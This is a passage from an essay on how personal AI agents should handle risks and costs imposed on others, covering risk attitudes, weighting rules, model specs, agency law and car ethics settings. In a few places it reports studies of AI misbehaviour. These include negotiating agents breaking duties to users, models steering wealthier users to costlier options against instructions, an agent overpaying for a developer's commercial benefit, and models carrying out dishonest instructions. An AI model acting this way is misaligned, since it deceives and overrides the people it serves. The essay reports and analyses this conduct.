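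Suppose it would cost a homeowner $60 to clear the dry brush along a fence. Clearing it would reduce the homeowner's expected fire losses by $40 and the neighbour's by $50. The homeowner leaves the brush there, although clearing it is worth $90 to the two of them together. Few people would negotiate with a neighbour over such a small sum, but their agents could agree on a payment in seconds. If the neighbour pays $30 towards the work, the homeowner gains $10 and the neighbour gains $20.

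This works because only two people are involved, both have agents, and either can look over the fence to check that the work was done. It also needs a clear rule about who is responsible. If the law already required the homeowner to clear the brush, the neighbour would owe nothing.

Easier negotiation helps much less when a harm is spread over many people. In the earlier example, speeding was worth $80 to a traveller and added $580 of danger for pedestrians. If 10,000 pedestrians share that danger equally, each bears 5.8 cents of it. If the law allowed the car to speed, their agents could each offer the traveller one cent to slow down. The traveller should accept, because the total of $100 is more than speeding is worth to them. But the car slows down for everyone or no one, and one pedestrian's cent will almost never decide which. An agent loyal to a single pedestrian therefore has good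 reason to offer nothing, and if every agent does that, the car speeds.

Paying drivers to slow down would also reward anyone who threatened to speed. Giving every pedestrian the right to refuse would stop this car, but it would also let one agent that wouldn't compromise block a journey whose benefits far outweighed its danger. Pedestrians without an agent couldn't take part.

Bargaining is hard even in an insurance pool, where the members are easy to identify, because they can't tell which of them would leave without a payment. In the original five-person example, Amy and Ben gained $1,400 between them when everyone chose for themselves, while Cleo, Dan and Eve lost $3,800. If those three paid Amy and Ben a total between those two amounts to stay, all five could be better off. The payment should go only to people who would otherwise leave, but Eve's agent could also say that its user was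 healthy and about to go.

Amy's agent could solve this by proving that her expected claims are low, but then an insurer could offer her her own policy for $1,000. To keep her in the pool at $3,000, the others would have to pay her $2,000, and Ben would need $1,000 for the same reason. These payments total $3,000, which is what Dan and Eve save by being in the pool instead of covering their own expected claims. The bargain would keep all five insured, but Dan and Eve would pay as much as they would without the pool.

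## Whose attitude to risk should count when others are exposed?

Where people can't bargain over a risk, someone else has to decide how cautious an AI agent should be about it. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the right level of caution depends on whom the agent stands in for. A self-driving car could stand in for its owner, who would otherwise have made each driving decision, or for the designers and regulators who control how thousands of cars behave. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. It matters most when results are uncertain, because caution that seems reasonable in one decision can lead to many deaths when applied as a policy.

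### One rescue or a hundred

In Thoma's first case, an automated rescue centre has only one team to send to one of two accidents. At the first accident, the team would save one person for certain. At the second, it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, so it would save 1.5 people on average. Thoma thinks many people would still send the team to the first accident, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

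In the second case, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside while a car carrying two people comes up in the next lane. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. Changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average (0.002 instead of 0.003), but many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people.

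The square-root curve from the earlier examples can't explain this caution, because the third life saved is worth as much as the first. Someone who prefers the certain rescue is cautious about value itself, which philosophers call pure risk aversion. The standard way of building AI agents excludes this attitude, because developers give the agent a numerical goal and have it aim for the highest average.

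A designer may have to settle many such choices at once, which resembles a situation the economist Paul Samuelson described in 1963. He had offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and the colleague refused a single bet but was willing to take a hundred. Thoma's rescue case is the same bet with lives instead of money, since going to the second accident rather than the first saves either two more lives or one fewer.

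Across 100 independent rescues, the riskier policy saves fewer people than the cautious one only if it succeeds 33 times or fewer. The table gives the probability of that, and the equivalent probability for 100,000 independent lane decisions.

| | Cautious policy | Riskier policy | Chance that the riskier policy does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rescues | 100 people saved | 150 saved on average | 0.04% |
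| 100,000 lane decisions | 300 deaths on average | 200 deaths on average | about 0.01% |

In Thoma's car example, changing lanes has about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250 people in total, and staying in lane has about a 0.1% chance of killing fewer than 250. So making the cautious choice to stay in lane each time would almost certainly lead to more deaths overall.

Samuelson thought the colleague was inconsistent, because someone who would refuse the single bet no matter how much they had already won or lost should also refuse the series. Thoma's argument avoids this problem because it involves two decision-makers, a driver who may face such a choice once in a lifetime and a designer who decides all 100,000.

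The near-certainty also depends on how much better the riskier option is. Thoma considers a version of the rescue in which the riskier option has only a 34% chance of saving three people, so it saves 1.02 people on average. Over 100 rescues, the riskier policy would have a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the cautious one. Bringing that chance down to 1% would take about 27,000 rescues, far more than most rescue services would ever face.

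### What if the risks aren't independent?

If one coin flip decided all 100 rescues, the riskier policy would save either 300 people or nobody. Repeating the choice would only make the gamble bigger. Real risks are rarely that closely linked, but cars with the same software can share a flaw, just as members of an insurance pool can be exposed to the same hazard.

Suppose the 0.1% chance of a crash is an average. There is a 90% chance that the software judges speeds correctly and the true risk is 0.05%, and a 10% chance that it misjudges fast cars and the true risk is 0.55%. Over 100,000 lane changes, about 100 people die if the software is right and about 1,100 if it is wrong. The average is still 200, but the riskier policy has a 10% chance of killing far more than the 300 people expected to die if the cars stay in lane. More lane changes won't reduce that 10% chance, so a designer could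 reasonably prefer the cautious policy.

This weakens Thoma's argument in the case where it should be strongest. The same software controls all the cars, which gives a designer reason to consider them together but also means their errors may not be independent. Still, the designer can test the software and change it if crashes increase, which is probably a better response to a possible flaw than having the cars always stay in lane.

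Another argument for the riskier policies doesn't require independence. Suppose someone knows they will be one of the four accident victims but not which one. If the team goes to the first accident, their chance of survival is 1 in 4. If it goes to the second, their chance is ¾ × ½, or 3 in 8. They will either live or die, so even a very cautious person should want the higher chance. The same goes for someone who is equally likely to be any of the three people in the lane case. Their chance of dying is 0.1% if the car stays in lane and about 0.07% if it changes lanes. So the caution in these cases comes from the person deciding rather than the people in danger.

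But people often know which position they will be in. Someone who drives everywhere and never walks beside a road would only ever be in the other car. A policy of changing lanes puts them in more danger and brings them no benefit, even though it saves lives overall.

This doesn't mean that a developer should make agents neutral about money. Suppose 10,000 users are like the person in the earlier examples, who has $10,000, square-root utility and a 10% chance of an $8,400 bill. If full cover costs each of them $1,000, going without it saves them $1.6 million in total on average, but about 1,000 of them would end the year with only $1,600. Their total utility would average 940,000 without insurance and about 949,000 with it. A developer who wanted to maximize total utility rather than total money would therefore have the agents buy the insurance.

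### Copying the user or limiting the agent

Thoma thinks either solution to the moral proxy problem requires a real sacrifice. If agents stand in for their users, designers should let them be cautious, perhaps through a setting that each user can adjust. Regulators would then have to accept policies that almost certainly lead to more deaths. If agents stand in for designers or regulators, a few people impose one attitude to risk on matters that individuals used to decide for themselves. A user may then have to live with a decision they would never have made, such as leaving someone a rescue team could certainly have saved to attempt a riskier rescue that saves nobody.

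Responsibility also becomes harder to divide between designers and users. It seems unfair to blame designers for the total number of deaths if they built the cars to follow their users' caution, and equally unfair to blame a user for a gamble that makes sense only as part of a policy covering thousands of cars.

Some disagreements between users and designers disappear when everyone would benefit from a common rule. Thoma argues that disagreements about risk are different, because a common rule leaves the probabilities in each decision unchanged, so a cautious user has no reason to accept it. But such a user does seem to have a reason. Car owners are sometimes pedestrians, and other people's cars affect their chance of being hit, so they might accept a limit on their own car in return for the same limit on everyone else's.

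Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool exists to produce good outcomes, so its developer sets its attitude to risk or keeps it within narrow limits. They compare this with the different rules for people who act for others. A lawyer has to follow professional standards whatever the client wants, while a personal assistant and their employer can mostly agree their own terms. These arrangements depend on the stakes, whether people entered them voluntarily, and how they affect outsiders.

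By those standards, one car could reasonably be both kinds of agent. It could copy its user's attitude to risk when it chooses between a reliable route and one that is usually faster but sometimes jammed, while the developer sets its attitude to the risk of hitting people. This division wouldn't settle Thoma's problem, because the developer could still choose that attitude by guessing what a typical cautious driver would do, instead of asking which policy saves the most lives.

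Developers also have their own reasons to limit an agent's risk-taking. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a reckless agent can expose its developer to lawsuits and damage the developer's reputation. But these reasons apply mainly where someone would blame the developer, which may be why the chatbot in the Chinese hospital trial was more careful about medicines than about tests.

### Guessing how much risk someone else would accept

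If the exposed person's attitude should count, an agent needs a rule for using it. Thoma's survey *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes a choice between two medical treatments. One shortens a patient's life by 2 years for certain. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and a 90% chance of not shortening it at all, for an average loss of 1.8 years. Someone choosing for the patient might use the patient's attitude to risk, their own, or one fixed attitude for everyone.

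In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) combines the first and last of these. Buchak proposes using the person's own attitude if it is known, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, so that nobody could fairly complain that the choice was too risky. Buchak has suggested that it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains that an even chance of an improvement would then get a weight of one sixth instead of one half. A 50% chance of gaining $600 would be worth only as much as a sure $100.

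This could be an expensive default for an agent that buys insurance. If a simple power curve passes through that point, someone who values every dollar equally would pay about $2,000 for full cover against the 10% chance of an $8,400 bill, although the expected bill is $840. Agents with this default would keep many healthy people in insurance pools that risk-neutral agents would tell them to leave. But a user who didn't mind risk could lose more than $1,000 a year until the agent learned their attitude.

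Such a user would have a fair complaint, and Thoma points out in a survey that Buchak's 2017 article doesn't explain why complaints about too much risk should count more than complaints about too much caution. Other philosophers disagree about which kind of mistake is worse. Hecht argues that a gamble can be permissible when it gives someone a chance at a minimally decent life, while Jonker thinks people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution.

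Buchak (2026) argues that choosing a risk for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among several people. On one version of this idea, a person's possible futures are like separate people, and the worst off deserve the most concern, which would be a reason for caution. But as Thoma notes in a survey, this reason seems to apply equally when the person is known to be willing to take big risks, and then it conflicts with deferring to them.

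Bovens accepts that a decision-maker may reasonably be more cautious than the person they are choosing for, because they would feel responsible if something terrible happened. That feeling is understandable in a doctor or a parent, but it's harder to see why an AI agent should pass up a good opportunity for its user just to spare someone else the guilt.

People don't seem to follow any of these rules consistently. Polman and Wu found in a meta-analysis that what people choose for others has little to do with what they predict the others would choose. People are sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves and sometimes bolder. An agent that learned from such choices would therefore not learn a clear principle.

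Whether to defer to someone's attitude to risk also depends on what kind of attitude it is. Suppose the doctor picks the riskier treatment for a cautious patient, and it goes well. If the patient was cautious only as a way to get more years of life, they got everything they wanted. If they valued security for its own sake, they lost something despite the good outcome. Thoma compares the first kind of caution to a shopper's habit of always taking the left-hand of two identical lettuces, which someone shopping for them doesn't need to respect. Researchers measure risk attitudes with lottery questions, but an agent can't use the answers to tell which kind of caution its user has.

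### Can one cautious person stop everyone else?

When someone chooses for several people, should the most cautious person's attitude to risk prevail? The philosopher Richard Pettigrew tests this with three cases in *What we together risk* (2021). In the first, he and a friend are climbing a Scottish mountain when the weather turns bad. They agree about the chance of injury and how bad it would be, but Pettigrew wants to turn back and the friend wants to go on. Pettigrew thinks that if the friend had to decide for both of them, the friend should choose to turn back.

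In the second case, Pettigrew and a partner are deciding whether to stay in Bristol, which they know they would enjoy, or move to Paris, which might be better or somewhat worse. Pettigrew is again the more cautious one, but thinks it would have been fine for the partner to choose either city. The cases seem to differ because a disappointing year in Paris isn't a harm in the way a broken leg is. This suggests that the more cautious person should have a veto only when someone could come to real harm.

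The third case counts against that rule. A country of five million people has to choose between coal plants and nuclear ones. Everyone agrees on how likely a nuclear accident is, and that nuclear power would be much better than coal without an accident and much worse with one. Most people prefer nuclear power, but half a million cautious people prefer coal. Pettigrew thinks it would be acceptable to build the nuclear plants, even though they could harm people who never agreed to the risk. If the most cautious person could veto any risk to others, most driving would have to stop too.

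Mogensen reports that Pettigrew later proposed averaging the group's attitudes to risk, with extra weight for the more cautious ones. Suppose nine people treat an even chance of an improvement as one half, the tenth treats it as one sixth, and the tenth person's attitude gets double weight. The group would then treat that chance as about 44%. One very cautious person makes the group slightly more careful but can't stop it from acting.

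### When both people prefer the worse plan

The philosopher Simon Blessenohl found a deeper problem with respecting everyone's attitude to risk. Suppose one agent manages money for both Nate and Kate from the restaurant example. Each values an extra dollar as much as the last, but Nate judges a gamble only by its average payoff, while Kate treats a 50% chance of an improvement as if it were 25%. The agent can choose between two plans, whose payoffs depend on a fair coin toss.

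| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate plans | Nate $0, Kate $4,000 | Nate $10,000, Kate $4,000 |
| Equal shares | Nate $2,100, Kate $2,100 | Nate $7,100, Kate $7,100 |

Nate prefers separate plans, which pay him $5,000 on average instead of $4,600. Kate prefers them too, because equal shares are worth $2,100 + 0.25 × $5,000 = $3,350 to her, less than a sure $4,000. But equal shares pay $200 more in total whichever way the coin lands, and they divide the money equally. If the agent respects what both people want, it chooses a plan that is certain to produce less money and that divides it less fairly.

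*Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) describes the dilemma in general terms: it seems that we must sometimes choose between an act that everyone likes less and one that is sure to turn out worse. Ittay Nissan-Rozen shows in *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty* that one can construct such a case whenever one person goes by the average and the other gives even slightly more weight to the bad outcome.

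When the stakes are money, Nate and Kate could avoid the dilemma by taking equal shares and then trading risks. Nate would pay Kate $2,000 if the coin landed heads, and Kate would pay Nate $3,000 if it landed tails. Each would then have $100 more than under separate plans, whatever happened. AI agents could arrange such a deal cheaply and make sure both sides paid. They couldn't do the same with years of life or the risk of being hit by a car, so the dilemma remains for the physical risks that matter most here.

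Philosophers have proposed several ways to deal with what remains. One is to stop deferring to people's attitudes to risk and treat everyone as risk-neutral, which gives up the idea that Kate's caution is as reasonable as Nate's neutrality. Another is to count peace of mind as part of the outcome, an option Nissan-Rozen discusses for years of life. If someone would spend years anxious about dying early, a plan that removes the anxiety isn't necessarily worse, even if it gives them fewer years on average. This would handle some cases, but a person can prefer the safer option without being anxious.

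A third response is to accept that respecting people matters apart from the results. Mogensen argues that Buchak's proposal requires this. In his example, two people with the same cautious attitude face two gambles that differ only in which person gets which prize. If only the results mattered, the gambles would be equally good, yet both people prefer the same one. Mogensen thinks that an agent that ignored their shared preference would disrespect both of them, and that Pettigrew's averaging rule allows an agent to ignore it.

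Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, draws a different conclusion from a similar conflict. Two sick people can take a medicine that will fully cure one of them at random and leave the other ill, or a medicine that will certainly half-cure both. They want the first medicine if both are bold and the second if both are cautious. If we should respect their preference in each case, their final health can't be the only thing that makes one result better than another. Cibinel then shows that views which allow for this either neglect people's welfare in some important way or give some people's welfare priority because of their attitude to risk, even in choices that involve no risk.

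Buchak's 2017 article on how to distribute benefits across society faces a related objection. It argues that people who didn't know what position they would occupy should be cautious, and that society should therefore give extra weight to those who are worse off. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, replies that when outcomes are uncertain, this approach can recommend choices that everyone would reject, as well as choices that guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. The argument about the four accident victims also relied on that assumption, so it can't settle the matter for people who already know they are at more risk than others.

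### Risks that benefit the people exposed

Sven Ove Hansson, another philosopher, focuses less on anyone's attitude to risk than on whether the people exposed get something in return. Hansson starts from the idea that people have a right not to have others put them at risk. Applied strictly, this would forbid driving, so in 2003 Hansson proposed an exception for risks that are part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger each other, but each accepts this in return for being able to drive.

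This condition clearly rules out speeding to keep the traveller from being late, however much they hate lateness, because the pedestrians face more danger and get nothing for it. A policy of changing lanes is easier to defend, since most people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers. To meet the condition for someone who only ever travels by car, the policy would have to be part of a wider set of rules that leaves them better off, such as one that also makes other drivers slow down.

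Whether an arrangement meets Hansson's condition still depends partly on attitudes to risk. A bold person might think faster journeys are worth a little more danger, while a cautious person thinks the same arrangement leaves them worse off. The answer also depends on what the arrangement is compared with, because almost any traffic system benefits people compared with having no cars, but not compared with having slower ones. And an agent can't meet the condition alone on a single trip, since whether pedestrians benefit depends on how other cars behave and on who pays when someone gets hurt.

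## How should a personal agent weigh costs to others?

Developers can't wait for philosophers to agree about risk before deciding what an agent should do when helping its user costs other people something. Thoma's moral proxy problem is about how cautious the agent should be. A developer also has to decide how much other people's losses should count against the user's gain, and could build in any of four rules:

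- Loyalty: the agent does whatever is best for its user within the law.
- Limits: the agent serves its user but never puts anyone else in more than a set amount of danger.
- Weighting: the agent counts other people's expected losses, at some rate, against the user's gain.
- Disclosure: the agent tells the user what each option costs other people, and the user decides.

Under weighting, the agent picks the option a with the highest value of

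CE(a) − λ × E[C(a)]

CE(a) is the user's certainty equivalent for option a, and E[C(a)] is the option's expected cost to everyone else. λ sets how much weight the agent gives to a dollar of other people's losses. At λ = 0 the agent considers only its user, and at λ = 1 it gives a stranger's dollar the same weight as its user's.

Suppose one option is worth $100 to the user and costs other people $50, while another is worth $80 and costs them $10. If the agent gives other people's costs a weight of λ, the options score 100 − 50λ and 80 − 10λ. At λ = 0.4 the scores are 80 and 76, so the agent picks the $100 option. At λ = 0.6 they are 70 and 74, so it picks the $80 one. The choice flips at λ = 0.5 because switching to the $80 option loses the user $20 and saves other people $40, and 20/40 is 0.5.

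A loyal agent takes the $100 option. An agent that may not cost other people more than $40 takes the $80 option, and would still take it if the other option were worth $10,000 to its user. A disclosing agent tells its user that the extra $20 would cost other people another $40, then waits for an answer.

If only the total matters, λ should be 1, and the $80 option wins by 70 to 50. But hardly anyone gives strangers' interests as much weight as their own. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in 1982 that people may give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would, up to a point. If a user may count their own losses three times as heavily as a stranger's, an agent acting for them could reasonably use a λ of about a third, and would then take the $100 option.

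The formula has two weaknesses at any value of λ. First, it treats the people exposed as risk-neutral. An agent that shifted a 10% chance of an $8,400 bill onto someone with $10,000 would count a cost of $840, though that person would pay $1,164 to avoid the risk. Second, it gives a dollar the same weight whoever loses it. In an earlier example, someone with $10,000 faced a 10% chance of a $50,000 hospital bill, and going uninsured was worth as much to them as a sure $8,100. Full insurance at $5,000 would leave them with $5,000, which is $3,100 worse for them, but save the hospital an expected $4,000. At any λ above 0.78 (3,100/4,000), the agent would spend half of this poor person's savings on insurance to protect the hospital.

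### Three decisions

The table shows how loyalty, limits and weighting apply to a health plan, an urgent-care request and a car's driving style. The limit here is a one-in-a-million chance per decision of killing someone else. Under disclosure, the user makes each choice.

| | Loyalty | Limits | Weighting at λ = 1 | λ at which the choice flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should Amy leave her insurance pool? | Yes | Yes | No | 0.60 |
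| Should someone with a 3% chance of an emergency go to hospital? | Yes | Yes | No | 0.52 |
| Should the car use a brisker, legal driving style? | Yes | Yes | No | 0.34 |

Amy, the healthiest of the five insurance buyers, gains $1,200 by leaving the pool, and the other four pay $2,000 more in total if they renew out of habit. In a pool of 10,000 people with the same average claim, her departure would cost each remaining member only about 20 cents, but the total would still be about $2,000. An agent that ignored this cost because each share was small would ignore it for every user it had.

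A better objection is that the agent can't estimate the cost to others. It would need a good forecast of Amy's claims, which Picwell's tool couldn't have provided, and it would need to know how much risk adjustment already compensates insurers. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because buyers' readiness to switch plans cut insurers' profit margins and lowered premiums in the California simulation. An agent that kept Amy in her plan for other people's sake could easily cost her $1,200 and mainly benefit the insurer. Weighting is a poor rule for insurance until agents can make much better estimates.

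The hospital decision uses the made-up numbers from the triage example: a missed emergency is 100 times as bad for the patient as a pointless trip, which burdens other patients four times as much. Weighting raises the cost of a pointless trip from 1 to 1 + 4λ, so the agent recommends going if the chance of an emergency is above

(1 + 4λ)/(101 + 4λ)

That threshold is 1% at λ = 0, 2.9% at λ = 0.5 and 4.8% at λ = 1. But the agent rarely knows how busy the department is. Since a nurse sorts the queue, loyalty to the user is the better rule here if the agent describes the symptoms honestly. Telling users about long waits could do real harm, because it may keep the most considerate people at home instead of the healthiest ones.

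With the car, the danger is physical and somewhat easier to estimate. Suppose the brisker driving style saves its owner two minutes, which they value at $1, and adds a one in two million chance of killing someone. At $5.8 million per life, the added risk costs $2.90. That is within the limit, but 10,000 cars making two such trips a day would kill between three and four more people a year. A limit on each trip can't prevent this, so the developer would need a separate limit for the whole fleet.

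Limits work much better in the case of the traveller who hated being late. A limit forbids speeding there, because the danger was a hundred times the limit. Weighting at λ = 1 also forbids speeding in the original example, where $580 of danger outweighed an $80 benefit. But if punctuality is worth ten times as much to the traveller, the benefit rises to $800 and the car speeds. Weighting therefore lets people endanger pedestrians if they want something badly enough, or are rich enough to put a high price on it. A fixed limit prevents this, which seems a strong reason to put one on serious physical danger, whatever rule applies below it.

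### What developers tell their models

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published anything like a λ for its models. OpenAI relies mostly on loyalty, limits and disclosure, while Anthropic asks its models to use judgement to weigh harms.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two of these cover people other than the user. Harm minimisation requires a model to account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions and respect firm safety boundaries, and care requires it to attend to the circumstances of the people affected.

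The revision also gave users more control over one protection for outsiders. OpenAI added rules on side effects in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), models had to prefer actions that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible, and no user or developer could override this rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October 2026 revision lets users explicitly override the rules on side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but notes a Claude model's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

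Under the 2025 version, a model could consider what third parties would probably want when it interpreted an instruction. But it could not act as an enforcer of morality, or try to benefit humanity directly unless told to. An agent that kept Amy in her pool for the other members' sake would probably have broken that rule. The new version may well lead to the same result, since Mowshowitz considers the two philosophically and practically similar. In a passage he quotes from it, OpenAI warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model should instead point out consequences the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. OpenAI's examples are choices the user might regret, such as sending an angry email, but applying the same approach to other people's losses would mean disclosing them to the user.

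Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models acknowledges that clear rules are predictable and hard to manipulate, but generally favours applying good values to the situation. Claude's principals are its users and the businesses that deploy it. It should consider other people's interests but not represent them. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but bargain only for its own. Anthropic also compares Claude to a contractor who builds what the client wants but follows the safety codes that protect other people.

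For harms that no fixed rule covers, Claude has to weigh costs against benefits, including how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. It should hold back where the risks clearly outweigh the benefits. The word "clearly" works rather like a λ below 1, because the risks must exceed the benefits by some margin. In the earlier example, the $100 option brings the user $20 more and costs other people $40 more, and the constitution doesn't specify whether a cost twice the benefit clearly outweighs it.

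Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same request and choose the best policy for all of them. This helps with harms that are tiny for one user but add up across a million. But it also makes Claude act like a regulator, who Thoma thought would override people's own attitudes to risk.

### What does a human agent owe to outsiders?

People have hired others to act for them for centuries, and the law has fairly settled rules for it. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare those rules with the way computer scientists think about AI agents. A human agent owes their principal a duty of loyalty, so everything they do in the role must be for the principal's benefit. An agent who gets $10,000 to buy some goods and finds them for $9,000 can't keep the difference. The agent must also stay within their authority, which includes whatever they can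 reasonably understand the task to require.

The law protects outsiders too. A principal's wishes never override it, so an agent can't defraud or injure someone because the principal asked. In the United States, an agent who does so is personally liable even when following instructions. Agency law also encourages agents to reveal whom they act for, so that the other side can decide whether to deal with that person and knows whom to hold responsible. An agent who conceals that they are acting for someone else is usually bound by the contract themselves.

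None of this requires an agent to care about small costs spread over many strangers. A broker who moves a healthy client to a cheaper plan owes nothing to the members who remain in the old plan. Agency law therefore requires loyalty within limits, and legislators and courts deal with the remaining harms separately.

Riedl and Desai argue that computer science has done well at working out what a principal wants from incomplete instructions, but has neglected loyalty and third parties. Its standard picture of an agent includes a machine and its user or programmer, but not the other party to a deal. AI companies have largely trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Riedl and Desai want honesty and harmlessness to include loyalty to the user and disclosure to outsiders. They also point out that human agents behave well partly because they can face fines or prison, which software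 can't.

Recent work on agents' loyalty still gives outsiders little attention. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models as negotiators for a simulated user in disputes over refunds, medical bills, deposits and sales. Of the agreements they reached, 48% broke at least one duty to the user, for example by accepting a deal without a required approval or revealing the worst terms the user would accept. Adding one sentence that revealed this limit eliminated everything a rule-based agent would otherwise have gained above it.

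Liu's list of duties includes making no false factual claims on the user's behalf, which protects the other side. Liu designed a check for such claims but didn't use it in the reported results, so a model could get a perfect score while lying to a landlord. The results therefore provide no evidence about how honest agents are with outsiders. Current agents may also be more loyal to their users than the results suggest, because Liu ran the models with reasoning turned off or set low.

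### Can users trust an agent that considers other people?

Suppose an agent recommends that Amy stay in a plan that costs her $1,200 more than she needs to pay. She can't tell from the recommendation whether the agent is protecting the other members, has guessed that she can afford it, or is following a deal between its developer and the insurer.

The suspicion would be reasonable. In one of the tests by Priyanshu and colleagues, a user asked for the most affordable flight to Chicago. The model found a $91 economy ticket when it had no information about the user, but recommended a $601 business-class seat after finding three emails about finance in the user's data. Some of the models kept steering wealthier users to more expensive options even when explicitly told to find the cheapest. Riedl and Desai describe a case with a commercial motive, in which an agent finds an item at $425 but buys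 it at $450 because its developer has an arrangement with the seller.

An agent that quietly gave up some of its user's money for good reasons would make these abuses harder to detect. Users might also respond by hiding information or switching to a more loyal agent, and the strangers would gain nothing. So if a developer uses weighting, it should tell users what λ is and when the weighting changed the recommendation. A fixed limit damages trust much less, because the developer can explain it in advance and it is the same for everyone.

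Disclosure avoids the problem because the agent never acts against its user's wishes. But almost every purchase affects someone else, and users will stop reading the messages if they get one each time. OpenAI similarly warned in 2025 that agents that ask for confirmation too often can train users to approve everything automatically. An agent would therefore have to disclose only large costs, such as an unpaid hospital bill.

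How the agent asks may matter even more. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people to report die rolls, and higher reports earned more. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by setting its goal somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, and more than 80% of them set it to cheat to some extent. People who had to write explicit rules for the machine cheated much less than those who only set a goal, though more than those who reported for themselves.

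A vague goal probably makes cheating easier because nobody has to put the lie into words. An agent that offered a slider from "considerate" to "best for me" might make it easier in the same way, while a direct question about leaving the hospital with an unpaid $40,000 bill would be harder to avoid. But the experiment tested whether people were honest when the money came from the researchers, so it doesn't show how they would treat an identifiable victim.

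Köbis and colleagues also had people give written instructions to language models and to other people. Human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions less than half the time, while the models did so in most cases. Warnings in the prompt reduced the models' compliance, especially when they prohibited the specific kind of cheating, but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often. But some of the human agents wouldn't lie for someone else, and this provided a protection that nobody had to design. Replacing them with an AI agent that follows such instructions removes that protection unless the developer builds in a limit.

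### People approve of considerate cars but don't want to buy them

Buyers may prefer agents that ignore everyone else. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan studied this in six online surveys of nearly 2,000 Americans, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In one survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

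Asked to imagine riding with a family member, people rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car that minimised total deaths at 19 out of 100 on average, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. They still wanted other people to buy the cars that minimised total deaths, but most didn't want the government to require them. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it.

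These answers are about imaginary purchases and extremely rare accidents, and real buyers may care more about price and comfort. But the same pressure would apply to ordinary decisions such as how much room to give a cyclist. A company that sold an agent with a λ of 0.5 would be asking customers to give something up for strangers' safety while a competitor offered a λ of zero.

### Should everyone have to use the same setting?

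In 2017, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let a self-driving car's passenger choose any setting from egoistic to altruistic, in effect choosing λ. *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, argues against personal settings because they would leave people in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a selfish setting on a self-driving car makes its owner safer by an amount worth $10 a year, but imposes $30 of added danger on other road users. Every owner gains $10 by choosing it, whatever the others do. If they all choose it, each also faces an extra $30 of danger from everyone else's cars and ends up $20 worse off than if nobody had. An owner who alone chooses a considerate setting gives up the $10 and still faces the danger from the other cars. Gogoll and Müller conclude that a mandatory setting to minimise total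 harm is in everyone's own interest, so even selfish people should want the government to impose it.

The main reply is that this is paternalistic. The philosopher Jason Millar imagines a child falling in front of a self-driving car as it is about to enter a narrow tunnel. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar argues that a designer who settles this in advance takes a deeply personal moral decision away from the passenger, much as a doctor would by choosing a treatment without asking the patient.

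The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a patient who refuses treatment mostly risks their own life, while the passenger's choice may kill a child. Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, but this rule restricts drivers mainly for the good of others. Millar's objection is stronger when a passenger would rather take on more of the risk than the law requires. A government could address that by setting a minimum level of consideration for others and letting owners choose a higher one.

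The survey by Bonnefon and colleagues suggests that a mandatory setting could create a more serious problem by putting people off self-driving cars altogether. Suppose the cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the required setting would prevent 10 more. If the rule reduced adoption by even 2%, the lower adoption would lead to about 20 deaths, while the setting would prevent about 10. Gogoll and Müller compare a world of selfish cars with a world of considerate ones, and leave out the people who would keep driving themselves.

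Their argument is also much weaker for insurance. Most car owners gain when everyone else's car drives more considerately, but Amy already knows she is healthy, so she loses $1,200 a year by staying in the pool, even if every other agent stays too. A mandatory rule would take money from her and give it to people with higher claims. There may be good reasons to do that, but a government can do it more openly with taxes and subsidies than through a hidden setting in Amy's agent.

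## Which rules can protect others when agents do not?

A government, hospital or insurer can make rules that change which option is best for an agent's user, or that take the decision away from the agent. The rule that helps depends on how the risk reaches other people.

| Route | Rules that can help |
|---|---|
| Risk pool | Mandates, subsidies, enrolment windows, minimum cover, risk adjustment |
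| Backstop | Mandates, compulsory liability insurance |
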